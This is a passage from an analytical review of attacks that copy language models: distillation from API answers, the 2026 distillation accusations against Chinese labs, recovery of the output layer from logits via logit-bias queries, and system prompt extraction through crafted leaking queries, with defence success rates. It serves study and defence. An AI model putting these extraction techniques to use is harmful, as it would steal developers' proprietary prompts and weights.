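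On most tasks, the new attack closed about half the gap. In medicine, it had only a small lead over the better of the two older methods. It scored lower on ChemProt, and its 0.6-point lead on PubMedQA was smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead was larger in finance. With Gemma-2 9B, another open model, the new attack came first on all six tasks.

Li and colleagues also report that 150 queries brought the copy to 59.5% on MedQA, and that this already beat both older methods at their full budgets. But in their own table, one of those methods, EvoKD, reached 60.5%. The figure of 500 queries may also be too low. The published algorithm counts rounds, and the attacker calls the target twice in any round that includes a request for a correction, so 500 rounds could mean up to 1,000 calls.

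For a company with an adapted model, it matters more which model the researchers attacked. The text describes the targets as LLaMA models fine-tuned on medical or financial documents, but the results table names ChatGPT-4.1. If the table is right, the copies learned from a general model whose medical knowledge comes largely from public text. An attacker would then have had to say that it was interested in medicine, since open questions to a general model don't focus its answers on any one field. The experiment would also be little evidence of whether 500 questions can extract what a model learned from a hospital's private records.

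Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from medical or financial knowledge. Gemma's score on the sentiment task rose from 41.9%, which is low for a capable model on such simple work, to 68.5% after training on answers about financial concepts. Learning the expected form could account for much of that increase. Training a copy on the same questions with answers from another source would have separated the two effects, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

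### How often such copies agree with the original

Those scores all measure accuracy. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) instead measured agreement when they ran the same attack on GPT-4.1 to test a defence. With the defence switched off, 500 queries produced a LLaMA copy with these agreement rates.

| Field | Test | Agreement with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | MedQA | 62.3% |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | 50.2% |
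| Law | CaseHOLD | 41.5% |
| Finance | ConvFinQA | 37.8% |
| Finance | FinQA | 28.4% |

The two finance tests require calculations from company reports, so an answer can be wrong in far more ways than on a multiple-choice exam, and two models will rarely match by chance. That alone would lower agreement, so the table doesn't show that finance is inherently harder to copy than medicine. Doubling the number of queries to 1,000 raised medical agreement to 68.5%.

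Dai and Dong do not report how often LLaMA agreed with GPT-4.1 before the attack, but Li and colleagues' accuracies imply a minimum. One model was right on 49.0% of MedQA questions and the other on 75.5%, so both must have been right, and so agreed, on at least 24.5%. The attack therefore added at most 38 percentage points to the agreement, and probably much less, because models tend to find the same questions easy. The copy still answers three in eight exam questions differently from the original, which makes it a poor substitute. Its agreement is also far below the 99.2% that Xie and colleagues got from hidden representations on their own tasks.

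The hospital would start in a better position. It doesn't need to search for prompts, because its own notes are the right ones, and it has the correct codes for past patients. But it would struggle to cover every code. If the model assigns one code per letter from a list of thousands, 500 letters can't include an example of each. A year of ordinary use would cover many more, though rare codes would still be missing.

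### Does the method of adaptation matter?

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, compared how hard a model is to copy when it is adapted with LoRA, soft prompts or in-context learning. In-context learning trains nothing and places a few solved examples in front of each input. They adapted GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to sort text into between two and fourteen categories.

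The three methods were given different amounts of training data so that they performed about equally well, which made the comparison fair. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into fourteen subjects, in-context learning used 4 examples, LoRA 300 and soft prompts 800. The attacker knew the base model, saw only the predicted labels, and used those labels to train a copy with LoRA on the same base.

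Copies made with 1,000 queries agreed with the originals more than 80% of the time on DBPedia, for all three base models. Wen and colleagues concluded that all three adaptation methods were vulnerable. The attacker didn't need text from the victim's field, because inputs written by GPT-3.5 worked nearly as well as real ones in most cases, and sometimes better.

The choice of method made a much bigger difference to the secrecy of the training data. Wen and colleagues tried to tell whether a given text had been among the examples used for adaptation, allowing a false positive rate of 1%. On DBPedia, they identified 52% of the examples used for in-context learning, but only about 1% of those used for LoRA or soft prompts, which is no better than guessing. A hospital worried about patient records has reason to avoid in-context learning, but the company can't count on any of the three methods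 to protect its model.

These attacks threaten the company less than they appear to. The attacker used 1,000 queries to copy a LoRA adapter that had taken 300 labelled examples to train. That makes sense for an outsider with no labels, but a hospital that supplied the 300 examples and can download the base model could train its own adapter instead. If the base model is proprietary, the hospital can't download it to train an adapter, but it also can't run Wen and colleagues' attack as they ran it.

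### Style or ability

Researchers have disputed since 2023 what a copy learns from a generative model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed hardly any improvement on tasks that were rare in the training data. Switching to a stronger base model helped far more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

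For a hospital, that would mean a copied model whose letters look right but contain the wrong dose. The same paper also found that imitation worked fairly well for one narrow job, though it failed as a way to copy everything, and this worries owners of specialised models. On a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation and 15 after broad imitation of ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same kind as the test raised the score to 27, while ChatGPT itself scored 31.

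Later work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gave strong evidence that copies can learn more than style. In the *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on text written mainly by R1, its own reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that learned by trial and error without R1's text. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was ordinary distillation rather than theft.

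In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed much less text and took it from someone else's model, Google's Gemini. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning and answers. The model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it, or 17 when they made it reason for longer.

The results are compatible if copying mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. A thousand worked solutions contain little mathematics that wasn't in Qwen's pretraining data, but they show how to check a step or abandon a bad approach. The open models of 2023 had less knowledge to use, and ChatGPT's answers usually gave conclusions with little of the working. *Alignment-Aware Model Extraction Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) reports results that fit this explanation. Its attack trains the copy to prefer responses closer to the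 victim's, much as developers train models on human preferences. The attack copied some domain skills with fewer than 100 queries but did poorly on tasks that needed additional knowledge.

The company in the hospital example should therefore expect a copier to quickly learn its model's general method for turning notes into letters. A copier can learn local facts, such as which drug this hospital prefers for a given infection, only from answers that mention them. The hospital already knows those facts, so this slower copying protects the company mainly against outsiders.

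It also follows that written reasoning is worth more to a copyist than bare answers, and commercial services often withhold it.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of training their models on answers from its model Claude. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to them. The companies were alleged to be outside customers, not partners in an adaptation project. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies gained access through resellers.

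| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The reasoning experiments would lead one to expect this. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. Training on grades goes beyond the imitation described so far, because the model can try its own solutions and keep those that score well instead of learning only from what the original writes.

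Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The statement has two weaknesses as evidence about copying. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it published its conclusions without the underlying account data. It also reported the volume of the companies' queries without showing how much those queries improved their models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a longer argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic itself had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors over pirated books.

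Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, slightly more than the 500 queries in Li and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who wants general coding ability may need millions of answers, but in a case like the hospital's, an attacker who wants to copy a single medical task could get enough from one ordinary account.

Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI, also in February, sent members of Congress a letter accusing DeepSeek of continuing attempts to distil American models. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* described a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June.

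### How governments responded

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the administration would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable, but he named none of them. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, and complained that they sell for less. A copy can therefore do commercial damage without matching the original.

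A day earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a bill that would require the government to list companies that extract models and would let the president sanction them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but acknowledges that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one Chinese lab. Until then, the debate had relied on what the targeted American companies chose to disclose. Supporters thought new legislation was necessary because existing export controls did not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. A commentary from Fudan University interpreted the American response as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

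The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed world-class results. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking evidence and legal basis, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

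The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which it took as a sign of independent work. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. The complaint about evidence was stronger, since the American side had published little that an outsider could check.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a much more detailed accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy. Most of the abilities it lists are general, but DeepSeek's alleged targets include legal specialisation, so at least one campaign seems to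 have targeted domain skills as well.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after that period, and R1 had already appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. For Moonshot, the advisory lists GPT-oss-20b as a source, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download. These errors don't refute the main charge, but they make the lists unreliable for determining which answers trained which model.

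EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation. By late November, chip restrictions had become part of the same conflict. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. That forecast concerns computing power, which a lab needs whether it trains on its own data or on another model's answers.

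## Recovering parameters from output scores

A copy trained on another model's answers imitates that model but contains none of its weights. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered weights, to within a small error, from language models that OpenAI was selling at the time. This was the first precise theft of parameters from a deployed transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Most earlier attacks of this precision worked on small networks and relied on adjusting the input numbers by tiny amounts. That isn't possible with text, so Carlini and colleagues started from the output instead.

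### How scores reveal a model's width

A model's logits are the product of the output projection *W*<sub>out</sub> and the final hidden representation *h*, and the number of entries in *h* is the model's width. Imagine a tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Two prompts produce these logit vectors:

(1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1)

A third prompt produces (1, 2, 3, 0), which is the first vector plus twice the second. This happens because *W*<sub>out</sub> has two columns, and every logit vector is a weighted sum of them. Once an attacker has two logit vectors that aren't multiples of each other, every later one must be a combination of those two. An attacker who doesn't know the width can therefore keep collecting vectors until new ones are always combinations of earlier ones. The width is the number of independent vectors collected.

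Real scores contain rounding errors, so no vector is an exact combination of the others. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, handles this by finding the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors spreads out and giving each direction a number, its singular value, that measures the spread. The three toy vectors have singular values of about 4.12, 2.45 and 0. With rounding, the third would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

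Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them the estimated width was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because, at the model's default numerical precision, its hidden representations varied in only 757 directions.

An attacker can also use the scores to learn how a model rescales *h* before the last layer. Unlike its main alternative, RMSNorm, the common method LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, which removes one dimension. Carlini and colleagues detected the missing dimension in the scores of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

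### From the width to the layer

The same decomposition yields a set of columns that span the same space as the columns of *W*<sub>out</sub>. In the toy case, the attacker could simply take the first two logit vectors as the columns. The three hidden representations would then be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). But doubling the first column and halving the first entry of every hidden representation would give exactly the same logits. In general, for any invertible matrix *G*,

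*W*<sub>out</sub> *h* = (*W*<sub>out</sub> *G*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup> *h*)

so the attacker learns *W*<sub>out</sub> *G* without knowing *G*. A LoRA adapter's two thin matrices have the same kind of ambiguity. *G* contains four unknown numbers in the toy case and about a million in ada, which has a width of 1,024.

To measure their success, Carlini and colleagues chose the *G* that best aligned the recovered matrix with the real one and calculated the remaining error. On the open models, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. A real attacker wouldn't have the original matrix, so they would be left with the unaligned version.

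### Rebuilding full logits from five scores

No provider offered full logits. Until March 2024, however, OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit-bias option could change which five those were. An attacker could add a large bias *B* to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so that amount cancels when the attacker compares two returned scores. If *y*<sub>R</sub> is the log-probability of the favourite and *y*<sub>i</sub> that of a boosted token, the gap between their original logits is

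*z*<sub>R</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub> = *y*<sub>R</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub> + *B*

The paper prints this with the sign of *B* reversed. In the toy logit vector (1, 0, 1, 2), the fourth token is the most likely. Adding 10 to the second token's logit gives log-probabilities of about −0.0006 for the second token and −8.0006 for the fourth. Subtracting the second token's log-probability from the fourth's gives −8, and adding 10 gives 2, the true gap between the two logits.

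Each query reveals four logits, so a full logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, and the number of vectors the attacker needs is slightly larger than the model's width. Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs scores only for a subset of tokens larger than the width.

Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, found that OpenAI's interface gave slightly different scores when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. To account for this, they used the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens to tell which version had answered.

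They also found that fixed relations among the logits let an attacker get a full output with fewer calls. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second, so the first two determine the others. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, they estimated that knowing such relations would reduce the calls needed for a full output from 20,000 to 800. Attackers could learn the relations once and share them. Full outputs would help them train a copy on the original model's probabilities.

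### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
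| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole layer, up to the unknown *G*, in fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage, and later deleted the data. The paper says in one place that the full-layer attack worked on all five models, but the notes to its results say that the researchers left it out for the other three to protect the weights.

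Finlayson and colleagues did publish a width for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They reasoned that widths are traditionally powers of two, so the true width was probably 4,096 and about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the measurement. From the width, they guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters at a time.

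The inference from 4,600 to 4,096 is weak because model widths are not always powers of two. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 or 6,656. A width of 4,608, three times that of babbage-002, would fit the raw reading even if no outputs were corrupted. Only OpenAI and the researchers who agreed to keep the number secret know which is right.

### How providers closed the gap

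Carlini and colleagues had noticed the weakness in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to make changes because it had never offered a logit-bias option.

OpenAI's change stopped the bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities. The attack became more expensive but remained possible, because the bias still affected which token the model chose. An attacker can search for the bias at which a token overtakes the most likely one, which equals the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues needed about ten queries per logit for a simple version of this search and 3.7 for their best, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo,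 Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the simple search would raise the cost of mapping the logit space from $410 to about $16,400.

Even a much stricter interface, which returns only the top token's log-probability and lets customers lower a logit by exactly 1, can leak the probabilities of other tokens. In the discharge letter, amoxicillin had a probability of 0.67 and azithromycin 0.09. Lowering azithromycin's logit by 1 raises amoxicillin's probability to about 0.71, and an attacker can calculate the 0.09 from the size of that rise. This method needs one query per logit but recovers each one far less precisely.

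Removing the bias option altogether works better. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use the option to block unwanted words and steer what the model writes, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also showed how to disguise a model's width by adding dimensions of random noise, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

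Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should not change their interfaces, because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor much, while access to scores lets customers check whether a provider has quietly changed the model. Carlini and colleagues agreed that stealing one layer had no immediate practical consequences, but worried that others would extend the attack.

### What interfaces return today

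OpenAI's reference page still describes both options. Customers can ask for up to 20 log-probabilities per token, though they may get fewer. In 2026, developers reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that they got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 by switching reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. In one developer's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned an error for requests above one, but another developer's later request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4.

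Google officially introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), and Google Cloud's documentation describes the option. But a developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did return them. Another developer found no such option in a newer Google interface, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. These user reports don't establish why the scores were missing.

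A hospital that gets 20 unbiased scores per token can't use the published methods to recover the company's last layer, because different prompts bring different tokens into the top 20. The scores can still leak information about the text that produced them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, features of an input that nobody had asked the model about. This leak matters little to the hospital, which already has the letters, but it might help an intruder who finds stored scores without the letters.

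### Narrowing down the last layer

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to reduce the number of unknowns in the matrix *G*. Because models rescale *h* just before the last layer, every hidden representation has the same length and so lies on a sphere. Multiplying by *W*<sub>out</sub> stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who can measure the ellipsoid can work out the stretching. Only a rotation or reflection remains unknown, since neither changes a sphere. For a model of width two, this reduces four unknown numbers to a single angle and a choice of reflection. For ada, it would halve the unknowns from about a million to 524,000.

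The method needs much more data and computation than the basic attack. For ada, it would take more than half a million full logit vectors instead of slightly more than a thousand, and the computing time can grow with the sixth power of the model's width. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on an open model with 14 million parameters.

Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* why more queries wouldn't remove the remaining ambiguity. Rotating every hidden representation and applying the inverse rotation to *W*<sub>out</sub> leaves the logits unchanged for every prompt, so an attacker can't determine the rotation from any statistic of the logits.

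Khilar also tested how well random noise in the logits would protect a toy model of width 64. The attack found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. A company that adds noise may therefore protect its model's weights but still reveal the width. The small rounding errors from compressing a model don't hide the width either, since Carlini and colleagues found the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily when they stored its weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

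### Why the attack stops at one layer

The output projection in LLaMA 7B is a matrix with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model. A thief who had only this matrix couldn't generate text, because the rest of the network computes the hidden representation that the matrix takes as input.

The rank argument doesn't work on the layers below. They contain nonlinear functions, so their outputs aren't sums of fixed columns. Carlini and colleagues thought that no direct extension of their attack could recover the whole model.

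Khilar used a toy network to study what the scores can reveal about the part just below the last layer. The network's inputs varied in only eight dimensions, but a nonlinear block bent them into a curved shape that took up 40, much as a one-dimensional curve like a circle needs a two-dimensional page. Singular value decomposition gave 40 dimensions, while measuring the shape over small regions gave seven or eight. From this difference, an attacker can infer that a nonlinear block is there, but not what its weights are.

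Most of those weights turned out to be impossible to recover. The block's first matrix has 2,048 weights, and Khilar could change them in 1,792 independent directions, or 87.5% of the total, without changing any output. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the scores don't contain the missing information, not because researchers haven't found the right method.

That's true of the exact weights, but a thief doesn't need the part of a matrix that never affects an output. Different weights with the same behaviour would be just as valuable, and Khilar doesn't show that an attacker couldn't find them. The 87.5% figure also follows from the toy model's design, since its inputs use only eight of the 64 available dimensions. Khilar leaves the question open for realistic networks and describes the paper as a clearer account of known results, with some new observations, rather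 than a new attack.

### A private last layer on a public model

Losing one layer matters far more if it is the only secret part of the model. A company could download a public model such as BERT, freeze its weights, and train one new layer that turns the final hidden representation of a hospital letter into a score for each diagnosis code. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover such a layer exactly, apart from a shift that affects all classes equally and doesn't change their probabilities.

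The attacker runs each letter through a downloaded copy of the public model to get *h*, and gets the letter's scores from the company. In the toy case, an attacker who knew that *h* was (1, 0) for the first prompt could read the first column of *W*<sub>out</sub> directly from the returned logits, (1, 0, 1, 2), with no unknown *G*. For other values of *h*, the attacker solves linear equations, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression, but with the hidden representation as the input instead of the patient's age and blood pressure.

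The smaller standard BERT model has a width of 768, so for each class the equations have 768 unknown weights and one constant. The table shows the results of attacks by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on classifiers built on this model, first with BERT frozen and then with BERT fine-tuned along with the new layer.

| Task | BERT | Original's accuracy | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | Frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
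| Is a sentence positive or negative? | Fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Frozen | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

The classifiers that the attack copied perfectly weren't very accurate. Random guessing would score 33% on the second task, which has three possible answers. Fine-tuning the whole model made it much more accurate, but also changed its hidden representations so that they no longer matched the ones the attacker computed from public BERT. A company that adapts a public model better may therefore also be better protected from this attack.

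An attacker can partly make up for the mismatch by first training a copy on the original's answers, as Krishna and colleagues did, and then using the copy's hidden representations in the equations. The second step takes no extra queries. With several thousand queries or more, the two steps together usually improved on training alone, by up to three percentage points in accuracy and four in agreement, but with only one or two thousand they usually did worse.

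Ordinary text from the task worked better than random strings, so the hospital's normal letters would be good queries. At 100 discharges a day, the hospital would have 769 letters in eight days. If the company returned a score for every diagnosis code, having thousands of codes wouldn't slow the hospital down, because each letter would provide an equation for every code. If the company returned only the top 20 scores, each letter would provide equations for at most 20 codes, and collecting enough for rare codes might take years.

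### What an unchanged last layer can reveal

The space of logits that a model can produce depends only on *W*<sub>out</sub>, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one saved version of a small open model, Pythia-70M, and compared it with several versions from the same training run. The output lay in the logit space of the version that had produced it, but not in that of any other version tested, including those saved just before and after.

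A hospital could use the same test to identify the base model the company had adapted. If the logits fit the output projection of a public model, the company almost certainly built on that model and did not change its last layer. The hospital could then download the base model, and only the adapter would still be secret. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence, because even slight fine-tuning of the last layer changes the fingerprint.

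Comparing scores from before and after an adaptation could also give away the method. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible changes as follows.

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor their space | No update |
| The logits, but not their space | New hidden prompt, or tuning that left the last layer alone |
| The space, by a low-rank amount | LoRA |
| The space as a whole | Full fine-tuning |

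The LoRA row applies only if the adapter changes *W*<sub>out</sub>. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapters changed matrices inside the network instead, which would have left the space of logits the same, so this test couldn't have distinguished such an adapter from a new system prompt. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way of detecting low-rank changes to future work, although other attacks do infer an adapter's structure from scores.

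These comparisons need full outputs, which are now expensive or impossible to rebuild from a hosted model. A hospital that receives complete logits during joint training would already have them. But if the adapter lies entirely below the last layer, even a perfect copy of *W*<sub>out</sub> contains none of the adapter's parameters.

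## Stealing prompts

An attacker can recover a system prompt from a model's text output alone, whereas recovering the model's last layer requires output scores. Besides layout and rules, the hospital's prompt might include a few sample letters. If the company spent months testing the wording with doctors, a rival who obtains the prompt can skip that work.

Most prompts on sale are cheap. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptBase, a marketplace that lists more than 130,000 prompts, and puts the top price on such sites at $20. The value of a hospital's prompt is closer to the cost of writing it again, because it isn't a mass-market product. Many developers try to keep their prompts private. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had hidden the prompts of 3,945 out of 7,165 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. One application on Poe was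 a diagnostic tool made by a hospital.

There are two ways to steal a prompt without breaking into a server. In prompt leaking, a user gets the model to repeat its instructions. In prompt inference, which some papers call prompt stealing, someone works out the instructions from ordinary inputs and the model's answers. The hospital is well placed to do both because it sends the model notes every day and keeps the letters it gets back.

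### Why a model repeats its instructions

An application joins its system prompt *p* to the user's query *q* and sends both to the model *f* as one sequence. The response is

*r* = *f*(*p* ⊕ *q*)

where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. Markers that users can't edit show the model which part came from the developer, but the model reads the prompt much as it reads the doctor's notes. The hospital wants a model that quotes a lab result exactly when a doctor asks for it, and a model that can do that can also quote its own instructions.

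Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, attribute successful prompt theft to how models are trained. Developers train models to do what users ask, often without enough examples of malicious requests, so the models struggle to tell legitimate requests from attempts at theft.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes prompt leaks to a shift in attention, the mechanism that weights how much each earlier token influences the next one. During successful attacks, the weight on the developer's instruction to keep the prompt secret shrank over the first part of the answer, while the weight on the attacker's query grew. A defence designed to counteract this shift reduced leaks, which supports the explanation.

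### Searching for a query that works

Early attackers wrote their queries by hand. Hui and colleagues automated this with a program that used an open model and a small set of sample prompts to search for a short string of tokens that made the model repeat whichever prompt came before the string. The program first targeted only the opening tokens of each prompt, then lengthened the target in steps, because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. To attack a real application, they sent four such strings and kept the longest passage that any two answers shared.

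A reconstruction counted as an exact match only if it was the same as the original apart from punctuation. On five open models of six to seven billion parameters, an average of 82% of reconstructions were exact matches, but the program had searched on the same kind of model that it then attacked. Applications on Poe were harder to attack because the attackers didn't know which models the applications ran on. PLeak recovered the exact prompts of 68% of 50 applications, compared with 20% for the best set of handwritten queries.

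Hui and colleagues chose applications with public prompts so that they could check their results. The developers of those applications had little reason to guard their prompts, although when the researchers tested an application of their own, they got similar results for public and hidden prompts. The prompts were also short, averaging 97 tokens. A hospital prompt with sample letters could run to thousands of tokens, and exact recovery became less frequent as the researchers added examples to a prompt.

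### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. Das and colleagues tested this on five models, along with a version that puts safety instructions before and after the prompt, and a filter that blocks any answer containing the prompt or a long enough piece of it.

Their measure of success is looser than an exact match. Software turns the original prompt and the model's answer into vectors *a* and *b*, and the cosine similarity is

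cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful at 0.9 or above. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over three collections of prompts and three types of handwritten query.

| Model | No defence | One instruction | Instructions before and after | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
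| Falcon-3 (7 billion) | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

A single instruction seems to have protected both OpenAI models completely. But for each model and collection in that column, all three types of query have the same success rate to the last decimal, even where the rate is well above zero. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce that. Das and colleagues conclude that short prompts leak more easily than long ones on every model, but GPT-4.1 leaked most often on the long ones.

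Other evidence suggests that instructions are a weak defence. PLeak extracted the whole prompt in 91% of cases when the prompt contained an instruction meant to protect it, because the model recited the instruction along with everything else. Putting the prompt in quotation marks cut the rate to 49%.

Commercial applications leak their prompts about as often as the undefended models in the table. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe, and 1,064 of the 1,200 (89%) leaked. About 52% of the leaking applications contained an instruction not to reveal the prompt. The study doesn't report how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had such an instruction, but even if all of them did, about 80% of the applications with one leaked.

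Most of the targets had hidden prompts, so the researchers asked the developer to confirm a leak where they could. Otherwise they sent the same query ten times, looked for consistent content in at least seven of the answers, and had two people review the logs. A model that produces the same plausible but false prompt every time would pass this test, so the true leak rate may be somewhat lower.

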